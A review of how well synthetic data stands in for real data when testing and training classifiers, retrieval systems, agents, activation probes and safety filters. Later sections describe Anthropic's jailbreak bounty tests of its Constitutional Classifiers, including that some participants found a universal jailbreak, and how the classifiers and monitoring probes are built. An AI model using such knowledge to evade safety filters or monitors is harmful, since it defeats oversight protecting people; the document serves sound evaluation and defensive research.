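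The systems consistently did worse on the human questions, which were often vague, than on the synthetic ones, which tended to be specific and technical. The top search result was often enough to answer a synthetic question, but on most of the human sets, a system that retrieved only one passage did clearly worse than the others. A developer with only the synthetic test might have concluded that one passage was enough.

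This probably happens because the generator is given the document before it writes the question, so it borrows the document's wording and asks about something the document answers. A real user hasn't seen the document. Stress sets could have the same weakness. If a generator writes each message from a description of a risk, the message will probably state the risk more plainly than a person in trouble would.

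Extra detail can also make a question easier. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) found in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* that most generators wrote longer questions than people did, and that the generators with the longest questions tended to produce the easiest tests. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the multiple-choice test that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the added detail steers a model towards the relevant knowledge.

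*YourBench* (2025) presents a tool that writes tests from documents, and uses it to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals. They may have seen the originals in training, since MMLU has been public for years. Faulty new questions could also have lowered the scores. When people checked questions the tool had written about other documents, they judged only about 85% valid.

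### Rankings depend on the generator and the systems

In the experiment by Gill and colleagues, the five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the synthetic version of DROP than on the real one, but their order stayed the same (ρ = 1). Scores on CondaQA rose much less, yet GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and the two rankings were negatively correlated (ρ = −0.3, τ = −0.2). How much easier a synthetic test is than the real one therefore doesn't show whether it ranks models correctly.

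GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated CondaQA questions but gained only three points, so the questions probably didn't simply favour it. Chance better explains some of the changes in ranking. Judging by the percentages, the original set had about 116 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of around eight points. Three of the five models were within three points of each other.

Majurski and Matuszek had 13 generator models each write a test from the same passages, 100 from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. They then compared each test's ranking of models with the ranking from the human-written questions. The table gives Spearman's ρ for some of the generators.

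| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Five generators combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |

More capable generators did not reliably produce better tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced better tests than GPT-4.1 in both formats. Most generators did worse with open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Without the human questions, a developer would have had no obvious way to tell that Llama 4 Maverick was a better generator of multiple-choice questions than Gemma 3 12B. Mixing questions from several generators is a reasonable precaution, though for open-ended questions the mixture did worse than Gemma 3 27B alone.

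Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in this study so that they made sense without the passage, and had added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. Maverick was also the generator with the best multiple-choice result, so it had helped to shape the test used to evaluate it. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewording and found little difference, which reduces this concern.

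They also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from open textbooks, and got a ρ of 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that nine (7.5%) were faulty or had faulty answers. That error rate may be tolerable in a knowledge test but not in a stress test for rare failures.

Averaging scores over subjects improves agreement. *YourBench* reports a ρ of 0.30 across all 56 combinations of model and subject, but 1.00 when each model's scores are averaged over the seven subjects. The paper bases the second figure on seven averages, although it describes eight models. Seven models would fall into the same order by chance once in 5,040 times.

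The lower figure means that a single score from one subject was a poor guide to the original score. A developer who tests a chatbot only on self-harm has the same problem, because there are no other subjects to average over. The test may still have ranked the models correctly within each subject. The figure pools all the subjects, so it would fall if the new anatomy questions were unusually hard and the new astronomy questions unusually easy, even if the models were in the right order on both.

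Rank agreement also depends on how the systems differ. Van Elburg and colleagues first compared four versions of a system that used the same language model but retrieved different amounts of text. Averaged over the four collections, τ was 0.84 for BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, and 0.67 for two other similarity measures. With four systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. For the relevance of the retrieved passages, τ averaged 0.08, which is close to no agreement between the synthetic and real tests.

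Van Elburg and colleagues then kept the retrieval settings fixed and compared five language models (four for one collection). Agreement was much worse, and τ was below zero for several combinations of measure and collection. They suggest that the questions were too simple and specific to show differences between the models, and that GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o, one of the models under test. Neither problem would affect the retrieval comparison as much, because all four versions wrote in the same style. The retrieval settings were also easier to rank, since retrieving more text generally helped on both kinds of test.

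In the real test, an expert produced the reference answers for the two Pega collections by editing the assistant's replies, which could favour models that write like the assistant. But the rankings also differed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

### Harmful posts and their rewritten versions

All of these tests used harmless questions. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, made a comparison closer to stress testing. They studied whether chatbots will carry out an ordinary task, such as translating or summarising a text, when the text is harmful. A language model wrote the harmful texts for their main experiment, so they ran a smaller one to check whether using synthetic texts changed the results.

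Chu and colleagues took 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and had language models with few restrictions rewrite them. OpenAI's moderation classifier still judged 184 of the rewritten posts harmful. The researchers then gave nine chatbots the real and rewritten versions of these 184 posts in nine tasks and counted, for each post, how many tasks led to a harmful response. Qwen3, the most vulnerable chatbot, averaged 4.91 tasks with the real posts and 4.97 with the rewritten ones. Llama 3, the most resistant, averaged 0.21 with both. No chatbot's averages differed by more than 0.1, and the nine chatbots ranked in the same order on both versions. The researchers report no significant differences, though they don't name a statistical test.

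This is good evidence that rewording a harmful post need not change how chatbots respond to it. But rewriting posts is much easier than inventing them, because a rewritten post keeps the subject, target and most of the severity of a real one. Invented posts also have to match what people post about and how often, and they can miss whole kinds of post. The experiment also excluded the 16 posts that no longer counted as harmful after rewriting, which had probably changed the most.

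Chu and colleagues conclude that synthetic data were suitable for their main experiment. But the data in that experiment were 1,357 texts that a model wrote to answer questions it had invented, and the comparison doesn't show whether such texts resemble real posts.

The experiment tested chatbots rather than the filters that moderate online posts. To test a filter in the same way, researchers would score it on synthetic posts and on a random sample of real ones, with people labelling both. The sample has to be random because posts flagged by an existing classifier, like the 200 in this experiment, leave out everything that classifier misses. Llama Guard 3's much lower score on human-written text suggests that filters' results could differ much more between synthetic and real tests than these chatbots' results did.

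### Earlier results with images

Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem some years earlier. They often tested models on photographs with artificial damage, such as noise, blur or simulated fog, and hoped that models that performed well on these would also perform well on photographs with natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

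Better models tend to do better on every test, so the team separated robustness from general accuracy. They defined a model's effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy expected from the standard test

The expected accuracy comes from a trend fitted to 78 ordinary models. If models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the changed one, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

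The main comparison used ImageNetV2 as its natural test, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Effective robustness to artificial damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Some types of damage were better predictors than others, but none was a consistently good predictor across the natural tests.

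Synthetic tests predicted real results better when the natural change resembled the artificial one. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks gave steadier answers across neighbouring frames of a video, where the picture also changes only slightly. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video test and 4.9 on another.

For the ordinary models, the standard test alone predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A synthetic test could therefore have ranked those models well just by detecting which were better in general. General ability could also explain the high rank agreement in some of the language studies. To find out whether a stress test adds information beyond the standard test, researchers would need to compare systems of similar general ability, or adjust for that ability as Taori and colleagues did.

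ImageNet-A is a set of real photographs that its creators chose because one model, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard test scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on the standard test corresponded to at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Other stress sets built from one model's mistakes may exaggerate differences between models in the same way.

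Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, examined whether a better choice of artificial damage would make synthetic tests better at predicting results on natural ones. They took 40 types of damage and measured how much training a model on one type protected it against another. They then sorted the types that protected against each other into six groups, including blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. Finally, they built thousands of tests from different combinations and measured how well each one predicted the loss of accuracy of 21 models on five natural tests.

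Synthetic tests predicted performance on natural tests better when their types of damage were more varied. One of the natural tests, ObjectNet, shows objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. For synthetic tests with six types of damage, the average correlation with performance on ObjectNet was 0.70 when the types came from two groups and 0.76 when they came from all six groups. The pattern was the same on the other four natural tests. With three types from every group, the correlation with ObjectNet was 0.80. These correlations are not comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy and used far fewer models. Their approach seems to have predicted results better than older sets of artificial damage did on ImageNet-A and on artistic pictures, but not on ImageNetV2.

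The method could also work for language. A developer could train a filter on one kind of synthetic example, such as slang, and see whether it improves on another, such as metaphor. If it does, the two kinds probably test much the same weakness, and it would be better to replace one of them in the test set with something else.

### Synthetic tests for small subgroups

Sometimes the real test is too small to be a good standard. If a model is right on 16 of 20 real examples from a minority group, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. A synthetic test with thousands of examples from that group would have almost no random error, so even if its estimate were off by five points, it would usually be closer to the model's true accuracy than the real test's estimate.

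Van Breugel and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea in 2023. It uses a generative model to create test examples where real ones are scarce and to simulate plausible changes after deployment, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review of image recognition research. The method estimated performance on minority groups more reliably than small real test sets alone. However, the generator may represent a group poorly when real examples of that group are scarce, and producing more synthetic examples can't correct this error, although it narrows the margin of error.

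Hofmeijer and colleagues also describe a study that tested object detectors in simulated environments and found many of the same trends as in real-world tests. They say synthetic data has been explored much less for testing than for training. Their review covers synthetic tests that change one factor, such as weather or lighting, and hold everything else constant. These tests can show what causes a detector to fail even if the overall failure rate is unrealistic.

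### Checks for agent tests

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, present a set of checks for synthetic tests of AI agents that use software tools. Each example in such a test contains a user's instructions, the correct sequence of tool calls and often a final answer, so a generator can get one part right and another wrong. The checks fall under three headings:

- Validity is the share of examples in which the supposedly correct tool calls or answer really carry out the instructions. A language model usually decides this.
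- Fidelity is similarity to a real dataset. The checks compare wording, the choice and order of tools, and the final answers. They also run several agents on both datasets and compare the agents' success rates and rankings.
- Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. One measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of distinct examples in the set, so a hundred copies of one example score 1.

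Two of the fidelity checks measure realism and coverage separately. Precision is the share of synthetic examples that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real examples that have a synthetic one nearby. When Wang and colleagues filled a dataset with copies of a single example, precision stayed near perfect because every example still looked realistic, but recall for the final answers fell sharply because the set covered less and less of the real data.

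In another experiment, Wang and colleagues blanked out words in the instructions and had a language model fill the gaps. As they removed more words, precision fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the pattern of tool use moved away from the original. The ranking of agents by their tool calls hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed these changes. Wang and colleagues explain that the more capable models kept outperforming the others even on distorted tasks. However, they used only three models, with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which almost any test could rank.

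They also used the checks to repair a dataset of requests for tourist attractions. They first removed 90% of the examples for half the attraction types, including sport and culture, then tried several ways to restore the balance. The scores below are averages of several measures, with 1 the best possible. The complete dataset scored 0.72 for diversity.

| Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
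|---|---|---|---|
| With examples removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Type of attraction swapped in the instructions | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| New examples by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| New examples by Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| New examples by GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Swapping keywords was quick but produced nonsense, such as a request for sporting attractions followed by a question about museums or concerts. GPT-4o mini gave the best balance of the three scores. The damaged dataset was missing most of its sport and culture requests but still had a perfect fidelity score, so the problem showed only in the diversity score.

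The "real" datasets in these experiments were three public benchmarks, so the results don't show whether a synthetic test with good scores would match production traffic. The fidelity checks also need a real dataset for comparison. A developer without one can still measure validity and diversity, but a synthetic set can score well on both and contain nothing a user would ask.

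## Experiments that train on synthetic data and test on real data

The comparisons so far gave the same systems two different tests. Researchers can also train one detector on synthetic examples and an otherwise identical one on real examples, then score both on the same real data, which neither has seen. Plein and colleagues did this with their tables of bank customers and loans.

This design is good at exposing features that the synthetic data lack. Suppose people in distress often write in slang, but a generator writes only standard English. A filter trained on the generator's messages will miss much of the slang that a filter trained on real messages will catch. Researchers can read the messages that only the filter trained on real messages caught to find out what the generator left out. They need to match the two training sets in size and in the share of harmful examples, since a difference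 in either can change the score.

A filter trained on synthetic data can do well on real data even if the synthetic data can't forecast the filter's failures. Suppose ordinary visitors to a website send about 20 requests a minute and attackers about 80, with a lot of variation in both groups, but a generator gives every visitor exactly 20 and every attacker exactly 80. A filter trained on this data might set its threshold at 50, roughly where real traffic would have put it, so it does well on real traffic. It makes no mistakes on the synthetic traffic, but it misses every real attacker who sends fewer than 50 requests a minute. Training the filter only requires examples that put the threshold in the right place, while forecasting its failures also requires the right number of examples on the wrong side of the threshold.

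### Network attacks

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to let investigators train attack detectors without using original evidence. They trained a generator on real records of network connections and used it to produce synthetic ones. They trained the same type of classifier on real records, synthetic records or a mixture, and tested it on real records from three public datasets. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic.

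| Training data | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | Kitsune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On CICIDS2017, a detector trained on synthetic data performed almost as well as one trained on real data, but training on a mixture of the two made it worse. Vela and Pellicer attribute this to the mixture's higher share of harmless traffic, about 78% compared with 60% in the synthetic set, which they say biased the detector towards classifying traffic as harmless. That is plausible, but they report no run with the balance corrected, and mixing did not hurt performance on the other two datasets.

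Synthetic training failed badly on those datasets. On Kitsune the detector caught every attack only because it flagged nearly all the traffic, and just 22% of its flags were right. Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features per connection, which was 78 in CICIDS2017, 45 in UNSW-NB15 and seven in Kitsune. They suggest a practical minimum of 30 numeric features. Three datasets are too few to establish such a limit, and synthetic training failed on UNSW-NB15 even though that dataset probably exceeds the limit. A developer who tested only on CICIDS2017 would have concluded that synthetic data could replace the real records.

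A high score can also reflect the make-up of the test data more than the quality of the generator. *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (Patel, Garg and Cherukuri, 2026) reports that synthetic training achieved up to 93% of the performance of real training. The best detector was 93.1% accurate after synthetic training and 99.8% after real training. But the labels came from an algorithm set to mark 10% of the traffic as anomalous, so a program that called everything normal would be about 90% accurate. The detector trained on synthetic data handled normal traffic well but did worse on anomalies, which security teams want to find.

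In *Knowledge-to-Data*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) used four language models to generate Wi-Fi traffic from technical documents and statistical rules. Detectors based on decision trees and trained on this synthetic traffic had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on real traffic, while neural networks scored only 0.67 to 0.80. The weakest network was still 96.9% accurate, because 97% of the traffic was normal. The F1 score of a tree-based detector fell to 0.72 on a recently disclosed type of attack for which the generator was given only a description.

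The method depended on real data, although the language models received no raw traffic. The team derived the rules from 100,000 real records and adjusted an early version of them until detectors trained on the synthetic data came close enough to the results of training on real data. As confirmation that ChatGPT had never seen the dataset, the paper prints a statement by ChatGPT, which can't reliably report what was in its training data.

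Experiments on malicious phone apps gave a similar result. In *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025), detectors trained on real samples were 97% to 99% accurate. Detectors trained only on generated samples did substantially worse on real malware, and adding generated samples to the real training data lowered the scores slightly.

### Hateful and toxic text

People who want to get past a hate-speech filter change their methods when the filter improves. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) examined whether synthetic attacks could prepare a classifier for such changes. They used two datasets in which people had written texts to fool a classifier over several rounds. One contained hate speech, and the other tested inference, the ability to tell whether one statement follows from another.

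The team trained classifiers on human attacks from an early round and then added synthetic ones. Two existing tools, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, made attacks by swapping individual words. Two new generators learned from the human attacks. One imitated them directly, and the other had an extra component that steered each text towards its intended label. Humans wrote all the test examples. The inference scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the hate-speech scores are AUROC.

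| Synthetic attacks added | Inference, same round | Next round | Last round | Hate speech, same round | Next round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Steered imitation | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

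Direct imitation raised the hate-speech score from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round that the generator had imitated, but gave no benefit on later rounds. Steered imitation gained about 0.02 on those later rounds, roughly the standard error of the results. The gains on inference were larger and lasted into later rounds. Word-swapping tools clearly lowered accuracy on inference, and TextFooler nearly halved it on the first round. The same tools made little difference on hate speech.

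TextFooler's attacks fooled the original inference classifier 96% of the time, compared with 78% for steered imitation, but they were worse training data. Neither the share of correct labels nor similarity to later human attacks reliably predicted which generator would help. About 1,000 human attacks were enough for direct imitation to improve results on later inference rounds, but 100 were not. Nobody tested the improved classifiers with new attacks made against them, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform once people adapted to them.

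*ToxiLab* (2024) tested whether open models could write toxic training data. Because of safety training, LLaMA produced usable hate speech in at most 10% of attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned another model, Mistral, on a mixture of human-labelled hate speech, violence and sexual content, and used its output to train a small classifier. Compared with training on text from the original Mistral, this raised the classifier's F1 score on human-labelled test data from 0.61 to 0.67 for hate speech and from 0.53 to 0.84 for sexual content. The score for self-harm, which was not in the mixture, fell from 0.56 to 0.54, but adding examples generated by a GPT model raised it to 0.79.

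The main results of *ToxiLab* include no classifier trained only on human-labelled text, so they compare generators with each other but not synthetic text with real text. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) makes that second comparison for models that rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on generated toxic text did worse than those trained on human-annotated text. A likely reason is the generated text's limited vocabulary. The human data contained 390 different insults, while one generator, Qwen3 32B, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times.

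Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to widen this range in *PersonaHate*. They had GPT-4o infer personas from real hateful posts on 4chan and combined these with general-purpose personas. Writing as these personas, eight language models then produced positive and negative remarks about 34 groups. A small detector trained on 67,000 of these remarks averaged an F1 score of 77.5% on four outside test sets, one of which was written by language models. By my calculation from the paper's results for existing detectors, Cardiff-RoBERTa averages 78.5% on the same sets, so the synthetic data produced a competitive detector but not a better one.

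Synthetic text can also supplement real text. *ToxiGAN* (2026) added generated toxic examples to four existing datasets and got better average results than the other methods it tested. Text from general-purpose language models, including GPT-4, helped less consistently.

### How many synthetic examples a detector needs

Generating more examples after a weak result helps only if the new examples contain something the detector has not learned. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) investigates this with activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. Developers use these probes to monitor what a model is doing because they need little compute.

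Checkervarty trained probes to detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The training sets had 10 to 590 examples, and the test conversations were built from existing datasets. The table gives AUROC with 80 and 590 training examples.

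| Generator | High stakes, 80 | 590 | Harm, 80 | 590 | Instructions, 80 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.802 | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.724 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.919 | 0.926 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.602 | 0.710 |

The probes for high stakes and harm improved little after 80 examples, while those for instructions gained as much as 0.21. To compare their needs, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the results:

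A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k controls its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. If a probe's AUROC starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9, m is the number of examples it needs to reach 0.7. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high stakes and harm, but 164 for instructions.

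When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on one kind of conversation at a time, the median half-gain size was only 7 to 11 generated examples for all three concepts, which suggests that following instructions is not simply a harder concept to learn. The concepts differed in how much training on one kind of conversation helped with the others. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. An example of an unjustified refusal, for instance, may do little to help a probe recognise a reply that contradicts a document. For a concept like following instructions, the developer needs enough examples of every kind of conversation.

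Real examples gave the same ordering but lower transfer scores, at 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. A generator may give different kinds of conversation a common style, which would make them look more alike than real ones. This matters because Checkervarty suggests using the transfer score, T, to estimate how much data a concept needs. If the concept covers K kinds of conversation, a mixed set should need R times as many examples as a set of just the right kind, where

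R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The instruction tests contained six kinds. The transfer score gives an R of 3 when calculated from generated examples and 5.1 when calculated from real ones. The measured R was about 5 in both cases, so a developer with only generated examples would have underestimated the need.

More synthetic data also did not close the quality gap with real data. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind scored 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated examples of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Performance improved by up to 0.23 on some tests when a language model read real examples and then wrote better instructions for the generator.

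The comparison partly mixed synthetic and real data. Checkervarty used held-out examples from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training, which a developer with no real data couldn't do. Some of the "real" conversations also contained constructed replies, such as a standard refusal inserted as the wrong answer. Three concepts are too few to show how widely the result applies, but a developer can repeat the transfer measurement for a new concept.

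### Constitutional Classifiers

At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used synthetic data to build filters against deliberate attackers. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get a chatbot to give detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons. The team built separate guard classifiers for requests and replies as follows:

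1. It wrote a constitution with categories of permitted and restricted content. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explanations of school topics but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering these categories, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
4. Software made the examples more varied by translating and paraphrasing them and by imitating known styles of attack. A language model also wrote new attacks.
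5. The team added harmless material that it had collected from outside contractors.
6. It trained the two classifiers on the results. The reply classifier learned to judge a whole reply from its opening words, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

The harmless examples are needed because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to block the whole subject. When a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

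Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to break it. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

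Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of an improved version of its classifiers on 10,000 synthetic attacks, of which 86% succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4% against a guarded one. Measuring the effect on ordinary users required real traffic. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

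In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight for five days, but then four participants did, one of whom had found a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% success rate on synthetic attacks could not have predicted this, because it measured how often a prepared attack worked, not whether a determined person could eventually find a method that worked on every question. Some conditions were easier than in a real attack, since participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

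### The 2026 system and its use of real data

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained on the same kind of synthetic data. The new system reads each reply together with the request, because harm can be hard to recognise from one side of a conversation. An activation probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The team developed the system in stages and had people test each version.

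| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Human attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, so the classifiers ran on real traffic without affecting the replies. The paper calls the result an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. By the same measure, the earlier design refused 0.073%, so the reduction was about a third.

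The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses. Testers found only one in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the earlier design's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the paid testing programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

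Real conversations were also needed to set the classifiers' sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the earlier design and its first replacement so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the earlier design refused 0.073% and the replacement refused 0.038%. Even using real conversations from another chatbot therefore overestimated the refusal rate, by a different amount for each system.

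The main results for both generations show that a filter built largely from synthetic data can work in production. They don't include a classifier trained on real attacks, so they don't show how much real training data would have improved the filter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers.

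## Experiments that plant known faults in a pipeline

When developers run checks on real data, they can count the faults the checks catch but not the ones they miss, because nobody has a complete list of the faults. One solution is to plant faults, record where they are, run the pipeline and count how many of them its checks find.

Suppose a developer hides 50 mislabelled conversations in a training set and a data filter flags 40 of them. The detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With ten planted faults and eight detections, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 49% to 94%.

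Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose the filter also flags 12 conversations with natural labelling errors. If it catches these at the same 80% rate as planted errors, the set started with about 15 and three are left. If it catches only 40% of natural errors, the set started with 30 and 18 are left. The estimate therefore depends on whether planted and natural faults are equally easy to find.

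### Searching for the most damaging data errors

Real errors in a table usually follow a pattern, unlike those planted by the simplest method, which is to delete or change values at random. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of those columns, they could predict which values were missing from the data in the other columns, with an F1 score above 0.9.

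The SAVAGE program searches for the pattern of errors that does the most damage. It can plant missing values, wrong labels or selection bias, which makes some groups less likely to appear in the data. The search has two levels. The upper level chooses which columns determine where the errors fall. It tries single columns first, keeps the most damaging choices and adds another column to each. The lower level tunes details such as the age range affected and the share of matching rows to corrupt. To score a pattern, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline, including any automatic cleaning, and tests the resulting model on separate data. Users can cap the number of corrupted rows and rule out patterns they consider unrealistic.

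In one experiment, a model trained on clean data predicted type 2 diabetes with an F1 score of 0.95. SAVAGE generated an error pattern that deleted values from the records of people who had the disease, had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. With a 10% limit on corrupted rows, this pattern lowered the score to 0.81, compared with 0.88 for a pattern that earlier researchers had designed by hand. With a 30% limit, the scores were 0.36 and 0.87.

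Random errors revealed even less of the weakness. The next table gives AUROC for models that predict income from census data after an automatic cleaning tool has tried to repair the missing values. For random errors, it shows the worst result from 100 attempts.

| Limit on corrupted rows | Logistic regression, random errors | Logistic regression, SAVAGE | Neural network, random errors | Neural network, SAVAGE |
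|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Some of SAVAGE's error patterns made the models perform worse than guessing, but a developer who planted only random errors would have concluded that the cleaning tool worked.

Methods meant to make models fairer also failed. When SAVAGE planted label errors in up to 10% of rows, a common method called reweighing raised one measure of unfairness to 0.49, compared with 0.22 without it. Another technique, conformal prediction, gives a range that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time. In a version designed to handle missing values, the ranges contained the true value 89% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

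The framework can describe several kinds of error occurring together, but the search planted only one kind at a time. Because the search looks for the worst case, its results don't show how much damage ordinary errors do. The census tables show that gaps follow patterns, but they don't show that those patterns are the most harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues measured damage to the model but didn't measure whether a data check would have caught the problem. A developer could measure that too, by planting SAVAGE's patterns and recording which ones the check flags.

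### Broken assumptions in research code

Analysis code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer because the data break a statistical assumption. To judge a new crisis helpline, for example, an analyst might compare suicide rates in a region that opened one and a region that didn't. The comparison assumes that the two rates would have followed parallel trends without the helpline. If the first region's rate was already falling faster, the analyst will credit the helpline with a decline it did not cause.

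*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, July 2026) presents ARA, a system that tests AI-written analysis code by planting violations of a study's assumptions in artificial data. One language model proposes a study plan and another criticises it until they agree. ARA then generates an artificial dataset with a known effect, in which the plan's assumptions hold, and up to three more in which an assumption fails. The code has to recover the known effect and report the violations. If it doesn't, ARA revises the code, for up to 12 rounds, before running it on real data.

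The team tested ARA on 33 research questions, each in a precise and a vague version, and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the analysis in one go. Claude once reported an effect in the wrong direction and ARA never did, but a single case could easily be luck. ARA gave no confidence interval in 24 of the 66 runs, twice as many as Claude. Some of those runs crashed, but in others ARA reported that the data lacked something the method needed, which is more useful than a confident wrong answer.

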